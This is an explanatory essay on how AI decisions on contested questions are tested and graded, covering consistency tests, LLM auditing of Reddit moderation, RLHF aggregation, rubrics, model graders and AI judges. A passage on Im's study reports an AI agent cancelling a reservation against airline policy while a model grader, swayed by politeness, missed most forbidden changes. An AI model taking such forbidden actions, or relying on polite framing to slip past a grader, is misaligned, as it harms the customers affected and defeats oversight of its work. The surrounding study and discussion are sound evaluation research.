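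Other tests change only the wording. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used Americans' complaints about financial firms. Language models, instructed to preserve every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to sound like people of different ages, places, education levels and social classes. Three AI systems then decided whether the firm should do nothing, take some action without paying, or pay the customer. Between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time, two versions of the same complaint received different decisions on whether to pay.

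The systems were slightly more generous to complaints that seemed to come from older, richer or better-educated customers, but the average gaps were at most half a percentage point. An audit that only compared groups could therefore have found little wrong, although the customer's wording sometimes decided whether she got any money. Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one standard style first. This removed most of one system's gaps between groups but did not make its decisions about individual complaints more stable.

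It is hard to change the wording without changing anything else. When two other language models compared the rewrites with the originals, one flagged 3.3 per cent of them for a factual change that could matter, and the other flagged 11.7 per cent. Decisions still varied among the rewrites that neither flagged. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 such tests on three language models, which failed 18 per cent of them on average. It warns that some of these failures are false alarms, because a paraphrase can alter the meaning and two different answers can both be acceptable.

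Whoever designs a consistency test must also decide which details should not matter. Priest decided in advance that vocabulary, grammar and politeness were irrelevant and that the customer's evidence and losses were relevant. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) asks language models to sentence the same crime as a primary, an intermediate or a higher court in China, and most people would expect the same sentence from all three. Remorse is harder to classify. One judge may think a burglar's apology shows that he can reform, while another may think he is only following his lawyer's advice. A test that treated the apology as irrelevant would count the first judge as inconsistent even though she was applying her values faithfully.

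A system can also pass consistency tests while making bad decisions. One that sentenced every burglar to fifty years would pass any test that only changed the wording of a case, and it would never give a shorter sentence for a worse criminal record. Developers may also fix only the kinds of inconsistency they test for. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each forecasting question, serious contradictions between its answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but those between its answers to differently worded versions of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

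### Patients who lose under every weighting

Some decisions are wrong whichever values people hold. Patients A and B, who are competing for a pair of lungs, have ratings of 1.0 and 0.3 for urgency and 0.4 and 1.0 for benefit. Add a patient C, who rates 0.2 for urgency and 0.3 for benefit and is like them in every other way that counts. If *w* is the share of the weight that goes to urgency, C's score is

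0.2*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 − 0.1*w*

A is ahead of C by 0.1 + 0.7*w*, and B is ahead of C by 0.7 − 0.6*w*. Both numbers are positive for every *w* between 0 and 1, so people who disagree about *w* can still agree that a surgeon who offered the lungs to C would be making a mistake. They could also agree on this without the formula, because C is less urgent than A or B and would gain less.

A fourth patient, D, is less clear-cut. She rates 0.5 for urgency and 0.6 for benefit, so her need is more urgent than B's and she would gain more than A. If the weighted ratings are added up, D scores 0.6 − 0.1*w*. She never comes first, whatever *w* is, because the better of A and B always scores at least about 0.68. But someone who thinks a good candidate should do reasonably well on both measures might instead rank patients by the lower of their two ratings. That would give A 0.4, B 0.3 and D 0.5, so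 D would get the lungs and C would still come last. People can contest the choice to add the ratings, but C loses under any rule that never counts greater urgency or greater benefit against a patient.

Amartya Sen thought that people could often act on a *partial ranking*, which contains only the comparisons on which all the reasonable views agree and leaves the rest open. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagined three children quarrelling over a flute. One is the only child who can play it, another is so poor that he has no other toys, and the third made it. Sen thought there could be good, impartial reasons for giving it to any of them. But presumably nobody would give it to a fourth child who has plenty of toys, can't play and had no part in making it.

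People can make a partial ranking more complete by narrowing the range of weights they will accept. If they accept any *w*, they can put A and B ahead of C but can't rank A against B. If they agree that urgency should get between 50 and 70 per cent of the weight, A comes first, because it overtakes B at about 46 per cent. If they accept anything from 30 to 70 per cent, A and B stay unranked, and a checker has no grounds to fault a surgeon for choosing either, though the surgeon still has to choose. Sen liked the story of the donkey that couldn't tell which of two haystacks was better and starved, when eating from either would have saved it.

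The more attributes people care about, the less often this check will catch anything. If patients' ratings on different attributes are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two patients is ahead on all *n* attributes is 2 × (1/2)^*n*. That is 50 per cent for two attributes, but less than 1 per cent for the eight in the US lung score. Clear comparisons are more common among real patients because they tie on some attributes, since most are adults who have never donated an organ. Even so, most of the choices people argue about are like the one between A and B.

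A computer that follows the lung score can't fail the check, because every attribute has a positive weight. It would pass whether the network gave urgency 1 per cent of the weight or 99 per cent. The check is more useful for decision-makers whose weights nobody has written down, such as surgeons or language models. It also relies on accurate ratings. If doctors have badly underestimated how urgently C needs a transplant, comparing the ratings won't reveal that the surgeon who passes her over has made a mistake.

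### Does the decision follow from the rules?

Many decision-makers have to follow written rules, and people who disagree about whether the rules are good can still check whether they were followed. On Reddit, a website made up of thousands of discussion communities, moderators remove posts that break the company's rules or the community's own. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), two Reddit employees, tried to check with an AI auditor whether a model had followed such rules in more than 193,000 decisions about posts. None of the decisions took effect on the site.

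Companies usually grade a moderation model by comparing it with human moderators. One common measure is F1, which combines the share of the model's removals that moderators also made (precision, or P) and the share of moderators' removals that the model also made (recall, or R):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

O'Herlihy and Català object that the rules often permit either decision, so a model can be marked wrong for a perfectly good one. They gave a second language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the post, the rules, earlier decisions and the first model's decision. They asked it to explain whether the decision followed from the rules, cite a rule, and assess whether the rules could also support the opposite decision. They did not ask which decision it would have made. It then rated the decision clearly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible, and the researchers counted the first two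 as defensible.

| | Random sample (26,902 decisions) | Sample with extra disputed cases (19,899 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against human moderators | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensible under the rules | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Rules could support the opposite decision | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Apparent misses that were defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Agreed with moderators but indefensible | About 6% | 5.8% |

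An apparent miss is a post that moderators removed and the model kept. The auditor found that keeping about four in five of these posts was defensible. About 6 per cent of the model's decisions matched the moderators' but had no basis in the rules, like the verdicts of Fischman's two judges, who agreed but were both wrong.

The gap between an F1 of 45.7 per cent and a defensibility rate of 92.3 per cent is misleadingly large, because F1 ignores posts that both the model and the moderators kept, while the defensibility rate includes them. Suppose the model and the moderators each remove 10 posts out of 100, but only 5 of the same ones. F1 is 50 per cent, although they agree about 90 posts. In the sample with extra disputed cases, the researchers counted 6,760 disagreements, which implies that the model and the moderators agreed about 66 per cent of the time. That is 21 points below the defensibility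 rate, whereas F1 is 33 points below it.

A moderator's disagreement was also a reasonable warning sign that a decision was indefensible, though it was usually a false alarm. The auditor judged 19 per cent of the decisions that moderators disagreed with to be indefensible, and the overall figures imply a rate of only about 9 per cent for those they agreed with.

### What more detailed rules changed

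The researchers also tested how much the wording of the rules mattered. The community r/AskReddit publishes its rules as short titles, as titles with brief descriptions, and as a full guide with exceptions and examples. One title bans questions "seeking professional advice", and someone who read only the title might not know whether it covers a question about what lawyers earn. The auditor assessed the same 37,286 decisions against each version.

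| Rules the auditor saw | Defensible | Rules could support the opposite decision |
|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 97.4% | 18.2% |
| With brief descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| Full guide | 98.1% | 7.4% |

Adding detail cut the ambiguity by more than half, and the brief descriptions accounted for most of the reduction. The effect was largest for removals, because a moderator needs a specific rule to justify removing a post but can keep one if no rule forbids it. This suggests that some disputes about moderation look more contested than they are because the auditor doesn't know what somebody meant.

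The ambiguity figures probably include some ordinary mistakes. When the auditor judged a decision indefensible, it usually also judged that the rules supported the opposite one, as it should have. Roughly a third of the cases the researchers counted as ambiguous in the random sample may have been such mistakes.

O'Herlihy and Català suggest letting software act alone only in communities where at least 90 per cent of its decisions are defensible and at most 15 per cent are ambiguous. They estimate that this would cover 78.6 per cent of decisions and cut the indefensible share from 5.66 to 2.72 per cent. That is a fall of about half, although they report it as 64.9 per cent.

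### Who checks the auditor?

All these figures depend on a language model's reading of the rules. The researchers compared its ratings with those of 121 people on 30 cases and found a correlation of 0.66. That is encouraging, but 30 cases are very few for a study of this size. They also had the model assess 100 difficult decisions a thousand times each. It rated 44 of them defensible in at least a tenth of the attempts and indefensible in at least a tenth. *LGMT* (2026) found a similar weakness in six language models, which sometimes changed their answers about whether a conclusion followed from its premises when researchers reworded the problem without changing its logic.

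A company might also replace its auditor with a newer model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) argues from nearly 15,000 judgments that a new model judge can change how answers rank, as well as how high they all score. If a moderation model's defensibility rate rose from 92 to 95 per cent after such a change, the company would need to have both auditors assess the same decisions to tell whether the moderation had improved.

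A lenient auditor will make any decider look good, and one that approved everything would find 100 per cent of decisions defensible. An auditor that favoured the first model's decisions would therefore have found more of them defensible, not few, as O'Herlihy and Català argue. They also used the same Gemini model as both decider and auditor in one of their calibrations. They have better evidence that the standard could rule decisions out. When they deliberately reversed the decision in 123 cases, their checks caught 115. But about 30 per cent of justifications with no real basis in the rules got through, including some that stretched a genuine rule to cover the case.

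The standard is also easier for some deciders to meet than for others. On a site where most posts break no rule, a model that kept every post would probably do well, but F1 would show that it removed nothing. The two measures are more useful together than either is alone.

O'Herlihy and Català work for Reddit, whose rules and moderation they studied, and the company would benefit if software could safely do more of the moderation. That is no reason to dismiss their results, but researchers with no stake in the answer should try to repeat them, preferably with several different auditors.

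Moderators might object to the whole approach because many of them enforce unwritten customs that regular members understand, while the auditor treated a decision as defensible if it followed from the written rules and earlier decisions. When a moderator removed a post for breaking a custom and the model kept it, the auditor could side with the model. Someone who thinks a community's customs should count as part of its rules would call that an error.

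Checking decisions against written rules also doesn't test the rules themselves. If a community bans all criticism of its moderators, a model that removes every complaint about them will have a perfect record. The US lung score leaves almost nothing to interpretation, so nearly every offer it generates follows from the rules, and an auditor could check the scores to four decimal places. If the network changed the weights so that patient B overtook patient A, the offers before and after the change would both comply fully with the rules in force at the time.

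## How are AI systems trained and graded on contested questions?

To train a language model to favor some answers over others, developers usually need a score for each answer. When the question is a sum or a programming task, software can calculate the score by comparing the result with the known answer or by running the code. Developers call such scores *verifiable rewards*. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that they are useful only where there is a ground truth to check against. If the question is whether four years in prison is a fair sentence for a burglar, the score has to come from somebody's judgment, which developers collect in several ways.

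| Method | What the developer collects | Whose judgment counts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | People's answers to each question | The raters, and whoever decides how to combine their answers |
| Preference comparisons | People's choices between two replies | The raters, and whoever recruits and instructs them |
| Rubrics | A list of criteria for a good reply, with weights | The authors of the criteria and weights |
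| Written principles | A document describing how the model should behave | The developer, and anyone it consults |
| A model as grader | Another model's scores | Whoever chose, trained and instructed the grader |

Developers often combine these methods. A company might write principles, hire people to compare replies using them, and then train a model to imitate their judgments and grade millions more replies. It can then be hard to tell whose judgment a score reflects.

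### When raters split 55 to 45

Suppose a developer asks 100 people whether a chatbot should write a joke about a religion when a user requests one, and 55 say yes and 45 say no. If the developer records the majority answer as the correct label, a model that always answers yes will score 100 per cent, although 45 people disagree with it.

*Total variation distance* measures how far the model is from the raters' spread of opinion. It adds up the gaps between two sets of proportions and halves the total. The model answers yes all the time and the raters did so 55 per cent of the time, so the distance is

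½ × (|1 − 0.55| + |0 − 0.45|) = 0.45

A distance of 0 would mean that the proportions were identical, and a distance of 1 that they did not overlap at all.

The developer could choose a different target. She could try to match the whole distribution of answers, let a particular group decide, such as the 40 raters who follow the religion (28 of whom said no), or accept any answer that at least 30 raters gave. The table compares three models on each target.

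| | Always answers yes | Answers yes 55% of the time | Always answers no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority label | 100% | 55% | 0% |
| Distance from the distribution (0 is best) | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Matches the majority of believers | 0% | 45% | 100% |
| Gives an acceptable answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agrees with a randomly chosen rater | 55% | 50.5% | 45% |

Matching the distribution is the right target for a model that a newspaper uses to estimate public opinion, and it may seem the fairest target because it leaves nobody out. But a chatbot that followed it when deciding what to write would treat two identical requests differently about half the time, and few people would want a court to choose between a four-year and a six-year sentence this way. The chatbot would also agree with the average rater slightly less often than one that always answered yes.

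The developer could reasonably ask the believers, since the joke is about them, but others might object that people should not have a veto over jokes about their own beliefs. She can avoid that argument by using a set of acceptable answers instead of choosing between yes and no, but she still has to decide how much support makes an answer acceptable. If she required support from 50 raters instead of 30, only yes would qualify.

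The Decoder reported that AI researchers usually collect three to five ratings for each example and keep the majority answer. If 55 per cent of a large population would answer yes and 45 per cent no, the majority of three randomly chosen raters will say yes only 57 per cent of the time, and the majority of five only 59 per cent. The recorded label will therefore match the population's minority view more than 40 per cent of the time. With 101 raters, the majority would say yes about 84 per cent of the time.

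### How training can exaggerate a small majority

Chatbot developers often ask people which of two replies is better, rather than whether a single reply is acceptable. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives each reply a score, *r*. A common formula for the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

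If 55 people in 100 prefer reply A to reply B, A's score should be higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. This small gap accurately reflects a divided public. But the developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, and a chatbot with no other objective would give reply A every time because A always scores higher.

Developers usually limit this by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the strength of the penalty is β, ideal training multiplies the odds of reply A over reply B by (55/45)^(1/β). If the chatbot originally gave the two replies equally often, it would end up giving A 55 per cent of the time with β at 1, and 88 per cent of the time with β at 0.1. The choice of β can therefore affect how often the chatbot gives the minority's preferred reply, though nobody may have chosen it for that reason.

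The raters may also be atypical. OpenAI employed 40 contractors for an early and influential use of this method on GPT-3. Its researchers warned in 2022 that the contractors were "clearly not representative" of everyone who would use the models or be affected by them (quoted in Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, *Position*, 2026).

Researchers were already trying to preserve disagreement among raters. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each rater would judge a comment. A developer could then specify the makeup of a jury, for example one with more women or more Black members than the original pool of raters, and the system would combine the predicted votes of raters who fit that description. This made explicit whose judgments the developer had chosen to count, though the votes were predictions about people who had never seen the comment.

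*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, described three ways a model could reflect several points of view. It could present a range of reasonable answers, let users steer it towards a perspective, or match the distribution of answers in a population. The first is attractive for a chatbot, because a user who asks about the burglar can read the arguments for both four years and six, but it offers little help to a judge who has to announce one number.

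### Raters who would accept either answer

Some of the 45 people who said no to the joke may have thought that yes was reasonable too. This is called *rating indeterminacy*, when a rater may consider more than one answer correct because the criteria have several valid interpretations. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how it affects the choice of a grading model. Developers normally pick the model that agrees most often with human raters.

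An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out the mathematics in detail. Under *forced choice*, a rater must pick a single option. Alternatively, she can give a *response set*, which contains every option she considers reasonable. A yes-or-no question has two options but three possible response sets: only yes, only no, or both. If a share *f* of the people who accept both answers choose yes when forced, then

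forced yes answers = (people who accept only yes) + *f* × (people who accept both)

Three very different groups of 100 people could all split 55 to 45 on the joke.

| | Accept only yes | Accept only no | Accept both | Consider yes reasonable | Consider no reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 | 45 |
| Group 2 | 55 | 0 | 45, who all choose no when forced | 100 | 45 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 45 | 55, who all choose yes when forced | 55 | 100 |

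The first group has a real dispute. Everyone in the second would accept the joke, and everyone in the third would accept a refusal. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the forced answers cannot reveal which group gave them, even if no rater makes a mistake. The developer could find out by adding a third option for people who accept both answers.

This affects the choice of grader because people and models that accept both answers may differ in which one they choose. If people tend to choose no and a model tends to choose yes, they will appear to disagree about cases on which their views are the same. A model with worse judgment that also tends to choose no in such cases could then look like the better grader.

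The final study covered 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case Guerdan and colleagues found, the usual method, based on forced answers, selected a grader that performed 31 per cent worse than the one selected using response sets.

The earlier version shows how the choice can go wrong. It compared five models as graders of toxic online comments. The data contained only forced answers, so the comparison relied on an assumption about what share of the people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If the share was 20 per cent or less, the model that best matched the majority label, Claude Sonnet 3.5, was also the best at deciding which comments to block. If it was 30 per cent, Sonnet made the same decision as the raters 55 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for Mistral Small, but the usual method still selected Sonnet.

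Asking for response sets seems a clear improvement, but it doesn't settle a contested question. A developer still has to choose how many people must consider a comment toxic before it is blocked, which Guerdan and colleagues call a policy decision. Response sets also give an advantage to people who refuse to compromise. In the second group above, 45 people prefer "no" but are willing to accept "yes", so "yes" has the support of all 100 people and "no" of only 45, a much wider gap than the original 55 to 45.

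### Marking an answer against a list

A developer can write a *rubric*, a list of things that a good reply should contain or avoid, instead of asking for an overall verdict. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, describes two uses for rubrics in training. They can supplement an automatic check, for example by penalising a mathematical proof that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, or they can be used where no automatic check exists.

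AI researchers call the second kind of task "non-verifiable", but this term covers both unknown and contested questions. Software may be unable to check whether an explanation of chest pain is accurate, but a cardiologist often can. Software may also be unable to check an opinion about the burglar's sentence, and finding a better expert would not help. Success with rubrics on medical questions is therefore only weak evidence that rubrics will work on moral ones.

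Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of scientific ones. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria, marking each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The small model then wrote 16 answers to each question, another model graded them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. In one version of the method, an answer's score was

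score = (total weight of the criteria it meets)/(total weight of all the criteria)

The researchers chose the weights by hand, counting an essential criterion as 1.0 and an important one as 0.7. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion and two important ones. An answer that meets only the essential criterion scores 1.0/2.4, or 0.42, and an answer that meets only the two important ones scores 1.4/2.4, or 0.58. If important criteria had counted for 0.4 instead, the first answer would have scored higher, 0.56 to 0.44. Like the weights in the lung score, these weights determine how much each factor counts, but they attract much less public argument.

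The method worked well. In one experiment on medical conversations, which the researchers scored against rubrics written by doctors, the results were:

| How the researchers scored answers during training | Result |
|---|---|
| A grader gave a mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| A grader gave a mark out of ten after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A grader used a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
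| A grader used a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A grader used a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the grader a reference answer was enough to produce nearly two thirds of the largest gain, so whoever wrote those answers had a lot of influence. In the rubric versions in this table, the grader also read the criteria and weighed them itself. Gunjal and colleagues found that this generally worked better than adding up fixed weights, but acknowledged that fixed weights are easier to interpret. On a contested question, the better-performing method would hide the weights, which are what people most disagree about.

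### Grading moral reasoning

Graders can also use a rubric to assess reasoning without requiring a particular conclusion. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, some about everyday life and others about an AI system acting on its own. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers, such as whether the answer identifies a relevant consideration or explains a trade-off. They weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed every rubric.

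A language model then decided which criteria each answer met. The researchers chose an inexpensive model that performed almost as well as the best one they tested. Its agreement with human experts, measured by F1, was about 76 per cent on the group of answers where it did worst. Two human experts also agreed with each other fairly well, so people seem able to apply the criteria consistently once somebody has written them.

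*MoReBench* tested whether its rubrics favoured particular conclusions by having one group of experts write good arguments for a randomly assigned side of 30 dilemmas and another group do the same for the other side. The two groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not statistically significant. The paper presents this as evidence that its rubrics do not favour one line of reasoning over another.

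The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the groups' averages would have been similar even if every rubric had given 0.3 extra points to one side of its dilemma. The researchers assigned sides at random, so each group would have argued for the favoured side about half the time. A better test would measure the score gap between the two opposing arguments within each dilemma and compare it with the gap between two good arguments for the same side.

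The rubrics also contain some value judgments about outcomes. About 8 per cent of the criteria concern whether a reply avoids illegal or harmful advice. Someone who thinks it is right to break an unjust law might give careful reasons for doing so and still lose points. Even a criterion about reasoning can favour one side. A rubric that rewarded an answer for discussing what the burglar deserves would penalise a person who thinks, after long reflection, that punishment should not depend on what people deserve. More than half the experts lived in the United States, and nearly three quarters were men.

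The 14 models in the study, which are now well behind the best available, satisfied on average 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but 48 per cent of those about logical reasoning, which covered how well they explained the way different considerations fitted together. Their scores in the study had almost no correlation with their scores in mathematics, programming or general reasoning. In a separate set of 150 dilemmas, the researchers told the models which moral theory to follow. The models averaged about 65 per cent on Kantian ethics and on utilitarianism, but 58 per cent on virtue ethics. A model may therefore be less faithful when asked to reason like Aristotle than when asked to reason like Kant.

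### Principles, and who gets to write them

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced *constitutional AI*, in which a developer writes principles and a model uses them to criticise and compare replies. The model's choices then replace many of the human comparisons in training. The principles are easier to inspect than the private reactions of 40 contractors, but they can leave a lot undecided. A model that must be both honest and kind still has to weigh the two when a user asks whether his poem is any good, just as federal judges have to weigh the four purposes of punishment.

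OpenAI calls its own document the Model Spec. *Collective Alignment* (2025) describes how the company asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible replies to questions that involved values. It found that their rankings mostly agreed with what the Model Spec seemed to require. Where they differed, the company changed some of its rules but left others alone or put off the decision.

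This gave outsiders some influence, and publishing the results let others see where OpenAI had departed from public opinion. But the company chose the questions, the participants and the method of summarising their views, and it decided which suggestions to accept. A rule with majority support would also have left the minority in the same position as the 45 raters who disliked the joke. In an earlier experiment in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project went further by asking about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, and training a model on the result.

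Developers also test whether their models treat political opponents alike. In *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic described giving models pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as one to defend a policy and one to attack it. A model then graded whether the two replies were equally helpful and well argued. In autumn 2025, OpenAI published a test that varied the political slant of its questions and checked the replies for faults such as covering only one side.

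These are consistency checks, so nobody has to decide which side is right. They suit a pair of requests such as the best arguments for a four-year sentence and the best arguments for a six-year one. They would be a bad way to grade essays arguing that vaccines do and do not cause autism, because the evidence favours one side. People can also disagree about which disputes deserve equal treatment. Someone who thinks flogging prisoners is barbaric may not want a chatbot to make equally eloquent cases for and against it.

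### When a model does the grading

Any of these methods may use a model to score answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that researchers now widely ask a model which of two answers is better, partly because such comparisons tend to be more stable than scores for a single answer.

Model graders' scores for the same reply can vary a lot. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) asked models to rate the same reply ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the grader's most common score. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also found that model graders were inconsistent from one run to the next.

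A developer can reduce this problem by averaging the marks a grader might give, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that this average consistently worked better than the most likely mark. Suppose a grader gives a reply a 40 per cent chance of 7 out of 10, a 30 per cent chance of 4 and a 30 per cent chance of 3. The most likely mark is 7, but the average is 4.9. Averaging is a good way to get more information from one grader, but it doesn't measure how much people disagree, and a grader may be certain about the joke even if people are not agreed on it.

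A grader can also be very consistent and still miss important errors. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested AI agents that handled requests from imaginary airline and shop customers. In one case, an agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy, but the conversation was polite and the model grader passed it. Across 2,160 conversations, the grader repeated its own verdict 98.2 per cent of the time but agreed with a check of the final database only 56.2 per cent of the time. It missed at least 10 of the 11 forbidden changes that human reviewers confirmed. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether a change should have happened with whether one did, although it had access to part of the answer key.

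Im could discover this because the database recorded what the agent had done. If a grader had consistently approved six-year sentences because they came with polite explanations, there would have been no comparable record of the right sentence to reveal it.

### Is every ground truth a verdict?

Some scholars think that ground truth always comes from somebody's choices, even when it appears to describe plain facts. Florian Jaton spent 30 months working with AI teams and studying them. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* (Issues in Science and Technology), he argues that people deliberately construct the datasets that define what an algorithm should do. Högberg and colleagues develop this view in a position paper for a July 2026 machine-learning conference. They argue that people must choose what to measure, which instruments to use, which categories to allow and whose interpretation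 to trust, so nobody simply finds a ground truth.

A well-known dataset labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous, but it includes mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class without recording which ones they were. In another case, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74 per cent of the time. When they merged the types into five and trained a new model, accuracy rose to 92 per cent.

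This seems to undermine the distinction between unknown and contested decisions. If a record of who reoffended is as much a human construction as a judge's opinion of the right sentence, perhaps both are judgments, and scoring a prediction of reoffending is no different from scoring a choice of sentence.

One reply is that a later event can contradict a constructed measurement, whereas only another verdict can contradict a verdict. Another example from Högberg and colleagues supports the claim about measurements. Developers had trained a model on public MRI scans, and undocumented processing of the scans had made its task artificially easy. When researchers tried the model on newly collected scans, its performance fell by 47 per cent. People had constructed both sets of scans, but they had not chosen that result. Similarly, if many people safely eat a mushroom labelled poisonous in the dataset,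 the label is probably wrong.

A critic could object that people have to interpret the later event too. The pathologists who examined the rats' livers disagreed about which ones had tumours, and an arrest record can be wrong about who committed a burglary. An event can correct a dataset only after somebody records it and decides to trust the record. But people can check a measurement in several ways that don't share flaws. Police records, interviews with victims and stolen goods in a suspect's garage could each be misleading, but they are unlikely to all mislead in the same direction.

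The second half of the reply is too strong, because evidence about deterrence can undermine a sentence that a judge chose only to deter people. It would be more accurate to say that events can contradict the factual beliefs behind a verdict, but not the weight it gives to each value.

Choosing a category can involve both contested and unknown questions. If a mushroom gives one person in ten a mild stomach ache, people who know exactly what it does may still disagree about whether to call it poisonous, so that part of the label is contested. Whether the mushroom causes the stomach ache is unknown until somebody finds out, and a dataset can be wrong about it however carefully people agreed on the label. Högberg and colleagues are right that every ground truth involves choices, and their advice to document those choices and try alternatives is sensible. But that doesn't mean new evidence can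 correct all of the choices equally well.

The 55–45 split among the 100 people who considered the joke is also a constructed measurement, because somebody chose the people and the wording of the question. A larger survey might find that only 48 per cent of the population would allow the joke. The developer's majority label would then be wrong about what most people think, but neither survey could show her whether the chatbot should write the joke.

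## What evidence could justify letting an AI make contested decisions?

Before letting an AI approve loans, a bank can test it without risking any money. The AI assesses every application, but the bank follows its loan officers' decisions and keeps the AI's answers for later. Suppose the AI disagrees with the officers about 800 of 10,000 applications. The officers approved 500 of those, and five years later 150 of the 500 borrowers (30 per cent) have defaulted, compared with 5 per cent of the borrowers whom both the officers and the AI approved.

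The AI was clearly good at picking out risky borrowers. Whether the bank should have refused all 500 depends on how it weighs 150 bad loans against 350 good ones. The officers refused the other 300 applicants, so nobody knows whether the AI was right about them, but the bank could lend to a random 50 and find out.

A court could run the same kind of test with an AI that sentences burglars. Suppose that in 9,200 of 10,000 cases the AI's sentence is within six months of what a panel of senior judges would give. If the panel's sentences are the ground truth, the other 800 count as mistakes. In five years, the court will know which burglars reoffended, but not which of those 800 sentences were right.

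### A wiser sentence can score the same as a careless one

Suppose the panel punishes heroin addicts too severely, and the court tests three machines.

| | What it does | Score against the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | Overlooks part of the criminal record in 800 cases | 92% |
| Machine 2 | Gives fairer, shorter sentences to 800 addicts | 92% |
| Machine 3 | Copies the panel, including its harshness to addicts | 100% |

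The careless machine and the fair one get the same score, and the copy scores higher than both. Training Machine 2 to score higher would teach it to treat addicts unfairly.

A high score shows that the AI agrees with the panel, and another panel might have produced a different score. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes training separate models on individual judges' past decisions and another on the decisions of many judges, then comparing them on the same case. An AI that matched one of these models perfectly could disagree with another.

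The court could read the machines' reasons instead, but good reasoning may not lead to the authority's answer. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) examined language models' reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The quality of a model's reasoning was almost unrelated to whether its prediction matched the court's decision. This may be because there were good arguments on both sides, or because the graders were unreliable. The human graders' agreement on how comprehensive the reasoning was came to only 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Model graders agreed with one another about which set-up produced the best reasoning, but their scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus.

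A more promising check would be to show the panel the 800 disputed cases again, with both sentences and the reasons for each, but without saying who wrote which. If the judges preferred the machine's sentence in 600 cases, they would have some reason to think they had made mistakes by their own standards. People who reject those standards would have no reason to be persuaded, and a well-written argument might also lead the judges to prefer a bad sentence.

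### Stricter than the judges

Experiments with AI as a judge have had the same problem. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model now several generations old, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied how sympathetically the defendant was portrayed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Only about eight judges decided each version, so the results for the judges are fairly uncertain.

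Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The opposite was true of the judges. Law students who had taken part in the earlier experiment behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried changing the model's instructions to make it act more like the judges, with little success.

Their later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, concerned which state's law governed a claim by a passenger injured in a car accident while a friend was giving him a lift. Some versions of the case used a firm rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others used a looser standard that favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Choosing between the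 two states at random would have been right about half the time.

People disagree about whether following the law more strictly than judges do makes a better judge. University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes a newspaper column saying that the judges' sensitivity to legally irrelevant details reveals either their "manifest fallibility" or "their superior wisdom".

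There is a good case for applying the law strictly. A defendant's chances shouldn't depend on how likeable his lawyer can make him seem, and people can plan their lives more easily if courts are predictable. But a judge may also see that a rule would produce an injustice its drafters never considered. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner pointed out that law students apply the law rigidly too, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" But students also lack experience, so their strictness may not be what makes them unsuitable. Posner and Saran think the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about law that scholars have not settled in centuries.

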